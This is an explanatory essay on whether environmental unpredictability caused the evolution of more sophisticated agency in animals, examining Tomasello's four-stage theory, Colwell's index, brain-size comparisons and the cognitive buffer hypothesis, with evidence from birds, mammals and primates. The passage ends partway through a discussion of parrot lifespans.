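# Does Ecological Unpredictability Drive the Evolution of More Sophisticated Agency?

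## The question and the concepts it needs

Psychologists who study the evolution of agency use the word for the way an individual organises its behaviour to pursue goals, adjusting its actions as it goes. Animals differ widely in how much agency they have. A lizard that sees an insect can chase it or leave it alone. A chimpanzee can compare two ways of getting a piece of fruit, pick one, and change course when it learns something new. The brain tissue needed for such comparisons uses a lot of energy, so biologists want to know why it evolved. One popular answer is that environments were unpredictable. A fixed response is enough when the same situation keeps recurring in the same form, but otherwise an animal that can work out what to do on the spot has an advantage.

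The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, traces decision making to situations of this kind, and his wider theory extends the idea to every step in the evolution of agency from early vertebrates to humans. Two older hypotheses are more specific about the source of the difficulty. In the cognitive buffer hypothesis it is changing habitats, and in the social intelligence hypothesis it is other individuals. Some AI researchers similarly ask whether richer training environments produce more agentic systems.

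All of these are claims about whether rising unpredictability caused the steps to more sophisticated agency or only accompanied them. It is fairly easy to find clever animals in changeable places, but much harder to show that the changeability made them clever. This is partly because "agency", "unpredictability" and "cognition" each cover several things, and researchers often measure one while arguing about another.

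### Feedback control

The simplest form of goal-directed behaviour is feedback control, in which a system compares what it perceives with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat's goal is the temperature set on the dial, say 20 degrees, and its perception is a sensor reading, say 18. It compares the two, and its decision is to switch the heating on. The heating warms the room, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats until the difference is gone. Tomasello models agency on control systems of this sort, including thermostats and self-driving cars.

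A foraging lizard works in the same way. Its goal is to catch food. When it sees a beetle a metre away, its situation doesn't yet match its goal, so it runs toward the beetle. If the beetle swerves, the lizard turns with it, and if the beetle slips under a stone, the lizard stops. Tomasello uses living lizards as stand-ins for the first land vertebrates. He thinks they make only go/no-go decisions, in which they either chase a beetle or don't, without weighing it against another.

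Stimulus-driven behaviour lacks the loop. One of Tomasello's human examples is swallowing, which happens when food reaches the back of the throat, without the person deciding anything. Such responses evolve where the same stimulus reliably requires the same response over many generations, so that natural selection can build in the pairing.

Feedback control is useful in an unpredictable world because it needs no forecast. Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Life in fluctuating environments* that an organism under feedback control responds to the distance from its desired state, whatever caused that distance. Similarly, a thermostat turns on the heat whether a cold front or an open window cooled the room. But the response is delayed, because it starts only after the organism has left its desired state. Organisms avoid this delay with what Bernhardt and colleagues call feedforward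 control, in which an outside cue triggers the response before the trouble comes. For example, copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, feed near the surface of the sea and swim down at sunrise. The changing light triggers their descent before the hours when fish can see them. Feedforward control works well as long as the cue predicts the danger, but misfires when it no longer does.

The same animals also flee when a passing predator bends their bristles. Bernhardt and colleagues class this as feedback because the copepod keeps swimming until it no longer detects the predator, though many people would call it a reflex. So the distinction between reflex and feedback control is less clear in real animals than in the definitions.

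Unpredictability on its own gives a reason to have a feedback loop, but not a reason to have anything more sophisticated. A thermostat copes well with unforeseen changes, though it is about as simple as a control system can be, and warm-blooded animals hold their temperature steady by feedback with hardly any behaviour. To explain the difference between a lizard's agency and a chimpanzee's, the argument also needs the premise that there are some kinds of unpredictability a simple feedback loop cannot handle.

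### Executive control

A simple loop lacks executive control, the set of processes that supervise action and attention. A common scheme, which Tomasello takes from the psychologist Adele Diamond, has three components. Inhibition is holding back a response that comes easily. Working memory is keeping information in mind and working with it. Cognitive flexibility is shifting attention or switching from one way of handling a task to another. Planning draws on all three and usually counts as executive too.

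Experiments with infants illustrate the idea. When a toy is behind a transparent barrier, babies up to about 11 months old tend to reach straight for it and hit the barrier. They can see the toy, but they can't suppress the direct reach long enough to go around. In another task, an infant finds an object under cloth A, then watches an adult hide it under cloth B. Eight-month-olds often search under A again. To search correctly, they must remember where the object went and inhibit the move that worked last time.

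Tomasello objects that the three components are different kinds of thing: inhibition is a process, working memory is a space in which processes run, and flexibility is a trait of a person or a process. He would rather treat them as parts of one regulatory system. This matters for the evolutionary question because an animal that walks around a barrier has shown inhibition on that occasion, but the test does not measure its planning. Behavioural flexibility, a still looser concept, means changing what one does when conditions change, by learning, innovation or choice. An animal may do much of this with very little executive control.

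### What counts as unpredictability

Variability is how much conditions change, and unpredictability is the part of that change that an individual cannot foresee from the information it has. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, similarly define uncertainty by how precisely an agent can predict an outcome from the available information. The same place can therefore be predictable for one species and unpredictable for another that lacks the right senses. Bernhardt and colleagues describe water in which oxygen drops at irregular times but always shortly after the temperature rises. An organism that senses the warming can anticipate the drop, but one that senses only oxygen cannot.

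Seasonal change is the most common source of confusion because it is large but regular. *Seasonality and predictability shape temporal species diversity* (Tonkin, Bogan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts Mediterranean climates, which swing between dry summers and wet winters on schedule every year, with parts of New Zealand, where a wet month can fall at nearly any time of year and the timing differs from one year to the next. The Mediterranean climate is more seasonal but also more predictable. An animal can meet a regular winter with a fixed habit, such as migrating or storing food when the days shorten, so the size of the seasonal swing is weak evidence of any need for flexible behaviour. Irregular change between years, such as a drought that comes in only some summers, is a better candidate for creating that need.

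How quickly conditions change relative to an organism's lifespan also matters. El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, happens many times in an elephant's life but only once in several generations of mice. Tonkin and colleagues, writing about life cycles, note that models predict organisms will evolve strongly in response to a cycle roughly as long as their lives, but may not if their lives are much longer or shorter. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* shows with models that when each period resembles the one before it, a population can follow the moving optimum by genetic evolution, without any individual having to adjust. The case for flexible individuals is strongest when conditions change within a lifetime.

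Harshness is different from unpredictability. A polar winter kills many animals but is highly predictable. The theory of human development in *Fundamental dimensions of environmental risk* defines harshness as the level of illness and death from external causes, and unpredictability as how much that level varies over space and time. This sense of "unpredictability" is narrower than an ecologist's because it concerns only danger. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* separates predictability from variability on the scale of a single day. It measured predictability by whether the food and activities that people planned in the morning had come about by evening, and variability by how often a food or activity was new rather than a repeat. Someone who eats something different every day, exactly as planned, therefore has high variability but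 no unpredictability.

In *Theory and measurement of environmental unpredictability*, Young, Frankenhuis and Ellis argue that the definitions of unpredictability in research on human development are too loose to put into statistical terms. More unpredictability also does not necessarily make cognition more useful. Hahn and colleagues note that using cognition to reduce uncertainty helps only in environments between full predictability, where there is no uncertainty to reduce, and full randomness, where there is nothing to learn.

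### Colwell's index

Ecologists who want a number for all this mostly use an index from Colwell (1974), in *Predictability, Constancy, and Contingency of Periodic Phenomena*. The calculation starts from a table with a column for each month and a row for each state, such as "wet" and "dry". Each cell holds the number of years in which that month was in that state. The index then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, which is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for the toss of a fair coin. In the form that Momenian, Alaei and Mostafazadeh (2025), in *Spatiotemporal changes in river flow seasonality and predictability using Colwell indices*, apply to rivers, with *s* the number of states:

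Predictability: P = 1 − H(state, for someone who knows the month) / log *s*

Constancy: C = 1 − H(state, for someone who does not) / log *s*

Contingency: M = P − C

Constancy is high when the state hardly ever changes. Contingency is high when the state changes in the same way at the same time every year. Predictability is the sum of the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

Take four imaginary places where every month is simply wet or dry. The formulas give these values:

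| Rainfall | Constancy | Contingency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same six months wet every year | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same single month wet every year | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1 |
| One wet month a year, in a random month | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Each month wet or dry on a coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rainy season that always comes in the same month scores 1, the maximum. If the same amount of rain falls in a random month each year, the score drops only to 0.59, even though an animal can no longer predict when the rain will come. The score stays that high because eleven months in twelve are dry, so "dry" is a good guess for any month. If the animal must breed in the wet month, the index misses most of what matters to it.

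This also happens with real rivers. Across the rivers of north-western Iran that Momenian and colleagues studied, the predictability of monthly flow had a correlation of 0.91 with constancy and only 0.51 with contingency, so a high score mostly meant a steady river. The score also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the data. Milhous (2012), in *Application of the Cowell Index to Monthly Streamflow Analysis*, tried different numbers of flow classes on a river in Guam. With only six classes, half of all months fell in the lowest one, and the river looked more predictable than it did with twelve. The index also assumes that an observer predicts from the calendar alone. An animal that can predict this week's weather from last week's, or rain from a change in the wind, faces less uncertainty than the index implies.

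Studies of brain evolution also blend several measures. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* combines the local average, seasonality and Colwell's predictability of both temperature and rainfall into one score for each place. This is sensible because these measurements are correlated across the globe. But a "variable" habitat may then be cold, strongly seasonal, unpredictable or all of these, and the score alone doesn't show which.

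### Relative brain size and shared ancestry

Researchers also need a measure of cognition that covers hundreds of species. Behavioural tests cover far too few, so researchers use relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size. Absolute brain size is unsuitable because bigger animals have bigger brains.

To get the expected value, researchers plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass for many species and fit a regression line. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.6 and passes through a bird that weighs 100 grams and has a brain of 1.3 grams. A one-kilogram bird on the line then has a brain of about 5.2 grams, so its brain is only four times as heavy although its body is ten times as heavy. If a real one-kilogram bird has a brain of 10.4 grams, double the expected value, its residual (the vertical distance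 from the line) is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A 100-gram bird with a brain of 2.6 grams has the same residual, so the two species count as equally "brainy". Researchers dispute how well the residual indicates cognition, let alone executive control.

Species are also not independent cases. If one large-brained ancestor settled in a changeable region and left forty descendant species there, while a small-brained relative left forty in a stable region, a plot of all eighty would show a strong link between brain size and habitat. That link might reflect a single evolutionary event, but an ordinary regression would treat the eighty species as independent evidence. Phylogenetic regression corrects for this by using the family tree to account for the resemblance between close relatives. A parameter, usually written λ and estimated from the data, sets how strong that resemblance is.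 At 0, the model treats species as unrelated, and at 1, it assumes as much resemblance as a trait drifting at random down the branches would produce. Researchers need the correction both when they fit brain size against body size and when they test whether the residuals are associated with habitat.

### Selection, facilitation and correlation

If larger-brained species still turn out to live in less predictable places after the correction, several histories could explain the link. Under selection, the habitat came first. A lineage lived in unpredictable conditions, its more flexible members survived better, and brains grew over the generations. Under facilitation, the larger brain came first, perhaps because of diet or social life, and later allowed the species to move into places where others failed. Lifespan could also explain the link without either one causing the other, since long-lived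 animals might tend both to have larger brains and to withstand bad years.

Under selection, unpredictability helps to explain why sophisticated agency exists, whereas under facilitation it explains where clever animals live but not what made them clever. Evidence that large-brained animals survive better in changeable places today is consistent with both explanations, because a trait can be useful for something that had no part in its origin.

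To tell selection from facilitation, researchers reconstruct the order of events on the family tree. If variable habitats select for large brains, lineages should have moved from small brains to large ones more often in those habitats. If large brains facilitate entry into variable habitats, large-brained lineages should have moved there from stable habitats more often than small-brained ones. Both can be true, since a species that enters a difficult habitat thanks to a large brain may then face selection for a larger one. The method relies on guesses about where extinct ancestors lived, mostly based on the ranges of living species. The order is even harder to recover for social unpredictability because, as Hahn and colleagues stress, a society results from its members' decisions, so any change in their cognition also changes the environment that is supposed to have selected for it.

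## Tomasello's claim that unpredictability lies behind every stage of agency

Tomasello set out his full theory in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). It starts from a limit on natural selection, which can build in reflexes but not knowledge of facts that differ from one birthplace to the next. On Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast, he gave the example of watering holes. Because they move, a young mammal can't inherit knowledge of where the nearest one is. It can inherit only the ability to learn where the water is and to decide when to go there.

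His other example is that squirrels everywhere inherit the habit of storing nuts for winter, but the best place for a particular nut depends on the soil, the roots and which other squirrels are waiting to steal it. The squirrel inherits the goal and the ability to decide, but has to choose the place itself. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) still argues from the same premise, that no organism can come prepared for every contingency.

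Tomasello writes that the challenges behind the evolution of agency "all involve one or another form of unpredictability in the environment" (p. 123 of his book, quoted in Spinuzzi 2023, *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*). He is more specific on pages 12 and 13, where he describes the four types of agency as responses to four types of uncertainty, "created mainly by four different types of social interaction" (quoted in Kling, *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*).

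Tomasello thinks other creatures are the main source of unpredictability. He must mean "social interaction" broadly, because the earliest agents on his list dealt mostly with prey and predators. His view is therefore wider than the social intelligence hypothesis, which is about living with other members of one's own group.

### The four stages

Tomasello begins with the tiny worm *C. elegans*, which he thinks has no agency. According to emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, part of a blog series on the book, the worm moves about and food either gets into its mouth or doesn't. A lizard could not live like that, because insects run away. It has to go where insects are, single one out and catch it, and it may be hunted at the same time. When the situation changes, the lizard freezes and then makes a new go/no-go decision.

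Tomasello uses squirrels to represent early mammals, which could compare options. In one of his examples, a squirrel on a branch sees a nut on a lower branch. It could jump, or go back to the trunk and climb down. It looks at the nut, then the trunk, then the nut again. Tomasello takes these glances as a sign that the squirrel is weighing two plans. He therefore credits mammals with an executive tier, a level of control above the basic feedback loop, where the animal imagines possible actions and their likely results. Spinuzzi links these new abilities to social competition, while Kling describes the problem as uncertainty about which path to food would work best.

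Tomasello thinks great apes evolved a further tier of agency, which monitors the executive one, to cope with the difficulty of foraging for fruit. According to emptywheel's *Great Apes as Rational Agents* (2023), fruit trees grow in small clumps and do not all bear fruit at the same time. Chimpanzees sleep in large groups and split into small parties to forage, and the dominant member of a party takes all it wants. A subordinate is more likely to get enough food if it can predict what the others will do. The further tier lets an ape reconsider a decision when new information arrives, or work out why a plan is failing. In one experiment, apes earned rewards for standing blocks on end. When the experimenters added a block with a hidden weight that stopped it from standing, the apes often inspected it carefully.

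Some of the evidence on apes also bears on why the tier evolved. Experimenters let chimpanzees learn that one kind of screen is see-through and another opaque. The chimpanzees didn't seem to take the difference into account when they followed a human's gaze. But they did use it when competing with a human who took food away if he saw them reach for it. This fits the idea that apes became good at judging what others see because they competed for food. However, the finding is about when living chimpanzees use the skill, not why it evolved, and the two tasks differ in more than competition.

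In Tomasello's account, early humans began to collaborate when more crowded surroundings made foraging harder. He compares chimpanzees with young children to show what this required. Chimpanzees that get their reward early in a joint task take it and leave, and dominant ones keep all the rewards for themselves if they can. Children stay until their partner has a reward too, and they almost always divide rewards equally. Each human partner had to align with someone who had separate goals and values, which Tomasello describes as about as risky and uncertain as things get. Around 150,000 years ago, collaboration expanded to whole cultural groups, whose members regulated one another through shared norms.

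The table shows the full scheme. It splits the human stage in two and uses the children and adults listed in emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* as living examples.

| Stage and living model | Challenge | Resulting uncertainty | Control added | Type of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed: lizards | Catching insects while avoiding predators | Where prey and predators will be | A basic feedback loop | Go/no-go |
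| Intentional: squirrels | Competing with others for food | Which plan will work | Executive tier | Either/or |
| Rational: chimpanzees | Contested fruit in scattered patches | What competitors see, want and will do | Second tier that monitors the executive one | Reflective |
| Socially normative, joint: young children | Food that is best obtained with a partner | Whether the partner will cooperate | Joint regulation by the partners | Shared between two |
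| Socially normative, collective: human adults | Living and working in a large cultural group | How people one may not know will act | Regulation by the group's norms | Shared across the group |

Uncertainty has a different role in different rows. Insects darted about before any lizard evolved a way to chase them, so their movement could have been a cause of the lizard's agency. In the human rows, though, crowding and hard foraging pushed people to collaborate, and they faced uncertainty about whether a partner would cooperate only after they began collaborating. This uncertainty could explain why people became better at collaborating, but not why they started.

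The ape row has a similar ambiguity. A chimpanzee could know exactly where the ripe figs are and that the dominant male will eat them. Its problem would then be scarcity and low rank, not uncertainty. It gains from reading the minds of other apes only if their behaviour varies in ways it can learn to predict. Arias-Vélez (2024), in *El simio egoísta*, goes further and concludes that the evidence is against competition for food as the setting in which primate cognition evolved. If so, Tomasello's explanation of the ape stage loses its main cause, even if the fruit supply was unpredictable.

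### Environmental complexity and hostile worlds

Two philosophers had already made related arguments. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition has the function of enabling an agent to deal with environmental complexity. But a complex environment can be predictable, like a forest with forty kinds of fruit tree that each ripen on a fixed date. An animal there would benefit from a good memory but would have less need to improvise.

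The thesis is about why minds exist and, as a reviewer in Times Higher Education pointed out, doesn't depend on any theory of how they work. Tomasello's claim is riskier because he ties particular kinds of uncertainty to particular levels of control.

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is more specific about which environments defeat simple control systems. As Spurrett summarises the theory in *The Natural History of Desire*, the simplest creatures have detection systems, which map a cue directly to a response. These work in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where an organism can directly detect the things that matter to it. In a translucent or opaque environment, the cues match the important facts only loosely. The blog Common Currencies (2015) explains that a hostile environment is one where competing organisms cause this poor match. For example, a small fish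 that snaps at anything that wriggles will often get food, but an anglerfish can use its lure to trigger the same response and eat the fish.

An animal in such a world does better if it checks several cues before acting, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. It also gains from response breadth, where the same information can lead to many different actions. The small fish might approach, circle, wait or leave. Decoupled representations are the extreme case. They are belief-like states that don't commit the animal to any one response. They place a burden on the animal, so selection favours them only where the improvement in behaviour outweighs that burden, as it can in opaque and hostile environments.

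A thermostat works only as long as its sensor reads the room correctly. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will leave the room cold, and checking the temperature more often won't help. Unpredictability therefore calls for more than simple feedback when the cues themselves become unreliable. Rivals, predators and prey often benefit from making cues unreliable, which is a better reason than changeability alone for thinking that other creatures drove the later stages of agency.

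Sterelny's argument is also limited, because he thinks it works for beliefs but not for desires. Tomasello's agents need both, since without goals they would have nothing to pursue. Christensen, in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, also disputes some of Sterelny's major claims, including his treatment of decoupled representation.

Both Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny explain features of organisms by features of their surroundings. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, objects that this underrates how much organisms shape those surroundings. In his simple simulated world, agents search a grid for food that never moves or runs out. They cannot sense each other, and only one can occupy a site at a time. They still change one another's environments, because whenever an agent moves, it closes one site to its neighbours and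 opens another. The neighbours then end up in different places, which changes the sites open to the first agent. Real animals, which hunt, mate, signal and deceive, must change one another's environments far more.

Bedau accepts that environments shape behaviour but argues that behaviour also shapes environments. This matters especially for Tomasello, who names other creatures as the chief source of uncertainty. When chimpanzees get better at anticipating rivals, they also become harder for their rivals to anticipate. This could explain why agency kept growing more sophisticated, since each improvement would create a need for the next. But then unpredictability is partly a product of agency, not simply a cause that came before it.

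Tomasello accepts that animals' choices can also shape their evolution. He gave Carroll the example of an imaginary population of lizards whose insect prey disappears from the ground. Some lizards climb trees to find insects and survive, and over generations their descendants evolve longer claws.

### Whether any evidence could count against the claim

Nobody has measured how unpredictable life was for the first mammals or the first great apes. Tomasello infers the abilities of ancestors from living species, then infers the challenges that must have produced those abilities. The anthropologist Kozintsev (2024) defends the first step in his review of the book, *Вверх по ступеням агентности* ("Up the Staircase of Agency"). We can't study the minds of extinct animals directly, he argues, so comparing living groups that branched off at different times is the only option. He is less satisfied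 with the gaps between those groups, because enormous stretches of time separate worms, lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees, and we know almost nothing about how minds changed in between. He thinks the apparent jumps between stages may partly reflect the choice of examples, which is a separate problem from the general objection that evolution is a tree, not a ladder.

The second step, from abilities to challenges, is weaker still. A scientist who finds that squirrels compare options can always think of some uncertainty that made comparing useful, so hardly any case could count against the thesis. Food is uncertain because it runs away, because it is patchy, or because a rival might eat it. Partners are uncertain because they make their own decisions. Even a regular winter becomes "unpredictable" if we ask whether a particular squirrel will find enough nuts.

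In its most general form, the claim is also nearly true by definition. If fixed responses suit predictable situations, and agency is whatever replaces fixed responses, then agency will turn up where situations are less predictable. Tomasello himself has a stricter standard. He told Carroll that he had learned from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that "humans evolved to be smarter" explains nothing, because selection always acts on a specific problem. By this standard, darting insects and contested fruit are possible explanations, and "unpredictability" is a name for what they have in common. The name adds to the explanation only if the unpredictability of each problem, rather than its danger or difficulty, selected for agency.

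Wolf hunts show how hard it is to separate the effects of unpredictability from those of danger. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, discuss studies of packs in Yellowstone National Park. When wolves hunt elk, success rises with group size only up to four wolves. Beyond that, some start to hold back and leave the work to others. When they hunt bison, which can kill a wolf, success keeps rising up to eleven wolves, and groups of four or fewer start a chase only about half as often as they do with elk. Downes and colleagues see at least some elements of joint agency in the bison hunts, although Tomasello reserves joint agency for humans. The obvious difference between the two kinds of hunt is that bison are more dangerous and harder to bring down. A defender of Tomasello's claim could reply that a charging bison is hard to predict.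 This may be true, but without a measure of how predictable bison and elk are, the same could be said of any dangerous animal.

A separate dispute is whether the human stage is uniquely human. Downes and colleagues also describe bottlenose dolphins off the Florida Keys, where one dolphin whistles before the hunt and then drives fish toward a waiting line of others. Sauciuc and Persson (2023) add that research comparing apes with children has relied too heavily on Western samples. The entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that if apes really did everything humans do together, it's unclear why they never built human-like cultures. This is a fair challenge to anyone who sees no difference between apes and humans, but it doesn't help identify what caused the difference.

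Tomasello's later work has mostly developed the architecture. His 2024 paper calls the third stage "metacognitive" and the human stage "shared" agency, and its summary of the evolutionary stages describes each one's control system but not the particular challenge behind it. In *Attention in evolutionary perspective* (2025), he argues that animals attend to whole situations relevant to a decision, not to isolated stimuli. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, he finds similar stages in children, who are goal-directed agents as infants and become intentional agents at 9 to 12 months and metacognitive ones at 3 to 4 years. He has also applied the scheme to artificial agents. If the developmental findings hold up, they are good evidence that the tiers are real and build on one another, but not evidence about why the tiers evolved, because a child could go through them in the same order whatever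 pressure had produced them.

The line leading to humans offers too few cases to test the thesis properly. Each tier appears on it only once, so other things that changed at the same time, such as body size, diet or lifespan, could be responsible. Birds offer a better test. Tomasello writes on page 44 that crows and parrots have almost certainly evolved executive control similar to that of mammals, presumably in parallel, but he leaves them for someone else to explain. If he is right about the cause, the ancestors of crows and parrots should have faced less predictable food or rivals than the ancestors of birds without such control. It would count against him if executive control appeared just as often in lineages with steady food and few rivals, or if it regularly appeared before food or rivals became less predictable.

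Tomasello guesses that creatures without a nervous system have no goals, so on his view bacteria would not be agents. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, reports that microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. Bacteria in complicated places seem to have evolved more ways of sensing and responding, without anything like an executive tier. This suggests that a demanding environment isn't enough to produce agency, and that a lineage also needs the right body and nervous system. But the protein count is a property of the bacterium, so testing whether complexity caused the proteins requires measuring the surroundings separately.

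Orangutans are a difficult case for Tomasello's account of the ape stage because they live mostly alone, yet he groups them with chimpanzees as rational agents. If competition within foraging parties produced the reflective tier, orangutans should have inherited it from ancestors that foraged in parties. Evidence that those ancestors were as solitary as orangutans are today would count strongly against his explanation.

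## The cognitive buffer hypothesis: flexible behaviour as protection against changing habitats

Tomasello's scheme is hard to test because each step on the way to humans happened only once. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is similar but covers animals in general, so biologists can check it against hundreds of species. According to this hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour helps animals survive when conditions change. If the berry crop fails, a flexible bird may switch to seeds or work out how to open a food it couldn't eat before, while a bird with fixed habits goes hungry.

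### From primate lifespans to a general hypothesis

The hypothesis grew out of a finding about primate lifespans. Allman, McLaughlin and Hakeem (1993), in *Brain weight and life-span in primate species*, compared species' brain weights with their longest recorded lifespans, controlling for body size. Among tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans, species with heavier brains lived longer and began to reproduce later. Leaf-eaters in this group had smaller brains and shorter lives than species with other diets. Lemurs and lorises showed no such correlations, perhaps because they are nocturnal or live on Madagascar, where competition and predators may be less of a threat.

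The same team then examined separate parts of the brain in *Brain Structures and Life-Span in Primate Species* (1993). The cerebellum correlated best with lifespan. The hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, did not correlate with it, which counts against the idea that primates live longer because they remember where food is. Only one structure correlated with lifespan in both groups of primates, a part of the amygdala that helps to regulate blood pressure and the stress response. Larger brains might therefore go with longer lives partly for physiological reasons that don't involve clever behaviour.

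Neither paper's main finding concerned changing habitats. The link to the environment came from the question of how large brains evolve despite their disadvantages. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, so the young are at risk for longer and start breeding later. *Large-brained mammals live longer* (González-Lagos, Sol and Reader, 2010) credited Allman's work and *Primate brains and life histories* (Deaner, Barton and van Schaik, 2002), among others, with proposing that animals able to work out responses to new problems have lower death rates, and that their longer breeding lives partly make up for these disadvantages.

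The ecologist Daniel Sol, who did much of the later testing, gave the hypothesis a broad form in 2009. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* summarises it as the idea that the main function of a large brain is to help an animal devise responses to new problems through general abilities such as learning and innovation. The problems can be social as well as ecological, and Sol left open which kinds matter most. This breadth makes the hypothesis easier to support, since a monkey that outwits a rival and one that finds water in a drought would both count in its favour, but it also makes the hypothesis less useful for deciding whether changing habitats or social life drove the evolution of large brains.

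### The causal chain

The hypothesis needs four things to be true, and each leads to its own prediction.

| Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Changing conditions pose new problems | Larger-brained species should live, and have evolved, where conditions change more |
| Flexible animals solve more of these problems | Larger-brained species should innovate more and cope better in unfamiliar places |
| Solving the problems raises survival | Larger-brained species should have lower adult death rates, above all when conditions change |
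| A longer life repays the cost of the brain | Larger-brained species should start breeding later but have longer breeding lives |

Unpredictability matters mainly to the claim about new problems, because an animal can prepare for a change that it can foresee.

If a larger brain delays breeding, it must also lower the death rate substantially to leave a bird with as many breeding seasons. Suppose a bird breeds once a year from the age of one and 35% of adults die each year. On average it gets 1/0.35, or about 2.9, breeding seasons. Now suppose a larger brain delays its first breeding until the age of three. If the death rate stays at 35%, only 42% of one-year-olds live long enough to breed, and the average falls to 1.2 seasons. To restore the original average, the larger brain would have to cut the death rate to between 21% and 22%. At 10%, the average would be 8.1 seasons, nearly three times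 the original.

This calculation leaves out how many young each season produces. It also gives the same result whatever lowers the death rate. Living on an island without predators would make up for the time spent growing a brain just as well as being clever would, so a link between large brains and long lives is only part of the evidence needed to support the hypothesis.

### Solving new problems

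People have often released birds in parts of the world where the species had never lived. Some of these releases founded lasting populations and others died out, so they serve as a natural experiment in how species cope with unfamiliar habitats. Sol and several colleagues used a global database of 645 releases of 195 bird species to test whether brain size was related to success. They controlled for the effort put into each introduction, since a small group can die out by chance, and corrected for similarities between related species and between nearby places. Species with larger brains for their body size established themselves more often.

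Under the hypothesis, this happens because larger-brained birds behave more flexibly. Researchers often measure flexibility by innovation, counting published field reports of birds doing something new. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports that, among 247 introduced species, the more innovative ones were more likely to establish themselves (p = 0.002).

These results support the claim that flexible animals cope better with new problems. They are much weaker evidence about unpredictability, because introducing a species is a single abrupt change, and its new home may have a steady climate. They don't test whether frequent change made any lineage's brain larger. They are also indirect evidence about adult survival, since a population can persist by breeding fast as well as by keeping its adults alive.

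*Smart Moves* found a similar pattern in amphibians and reptiles. Species with larger brains for their body size were better at establishing themselves in six of the seven regions compared, but in Australasia the smaller-brained species did better. One suggested reason is that food is scarce there, so the energy a brain uses matters more than what it can do.

*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports tests on 203 captive birds from 15 species of passerine, the group that includes crows, tits and finches. Species that were better at getting food out of awkward places had larger brains and had produced more technical innovations in the wild. But brain size was unrelated to reversal learning, in which a bird learns that one cue signals food and then has to learn that a different cue does. Of all the tasks, this one looks most like coping with a changing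 habitat. Larger brains therefore seem to help birds get food in new ways, but there is weaker evidence that they help birds notice when an old rule has stopped working. With only 15 species, though, the tests could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Survival and lifespan

If flexible behaviour protects animals, larger-brained species should die at lower rates in the wild. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, tested this with published adult death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, from the poles to the tropics. They had no brain measurements for 40 of the species and used the genus average for those, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Death rates vary from place to place and are hard to measure, so they checked whether the figures reflected real differences between species. About 80% of the variation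 was between species, and the rest was between populations of the same species.

Species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates. The Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) gives cockatoos and willow ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as examples. Between 6% and 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of the ptarmigan. On the simple calculation above, an adult cockatoo can expect between 8 and 17 breeding seasons and an adult ptarmigan about three. The two birds differ in many ways besides brain size, so the analysis controlled for region and taxonomic group.

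This is good evidence that large brains go with high survival, but an average annual death rate doesn't show what the survivors were protected from. If brains are a buffer against change, the survival gap between large- and small-brained species should widen after a drought or a hard winter. Studies of population size come closer to testing this. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* cites a finding that large-brained birds have more stable populations than small-brained ones when conditions vary, and González-Lagos and colleagues mention that British birds with relatively large brains were less likely to decline.

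González-Lagos and colleagues also used data on 493 mammal species to test whether longer lives compensate for the demands of a large brain. Larger-brained species had longer maximum recorded lifespans and longer breeding lives, measured as maximum lifespan minus the age at first breeding. The researchers controlled for metabolic rate, diet, habitat, latitude and the pace of reproduction. They also controlled for the number of scientific articles on each species, because an unusually old individual is more likely to be found in a well-studied species. They attribute the mixed results of earlier mammal studies partly to smaller samples with too many primates.

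Causation could still run the other way. In one standard theory, outside dangers set the death rate, and a low death rate lets a species grow slowly, which would leave time to build a large brain. Barrickman (2008), in *Evolutionary Relationship Between Life History and Brain Growth in Anthropoid Primates*, argued for the reverse with data on 13 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. She found that extensive brain growth slowed body growth and delayed maturity, and that species with relatively larger brains had longer adult lives. The delay and the longer life match the drawback and the benefit in the buffer hypothesis, but 13 species is a small sample for working out what causes what. Silva (2020), in *A synergistic approach explains the evolutionary connection between brain size and longevity*, describes a larger study by Jiménez-Ortega and colleagues, who compared several possible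 causal diagrams for 339 bird species. The data supported a direct link from brain size to longevity.

Parrots are a natural group in which to look for this link because they are both clever and long-lived. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (Smeele, Conde and colleagues, 2022) used zoo records of 133,818 birds from 244 species. It estimated life expectancy from deaths at all ages rather than using the longest recorded lifespan, which depends heavily on how many birds people have kept. This gave usable estimates for 217 species, ranging from under two years for a small fig parrot to more than 35 for the scarlet macaw.

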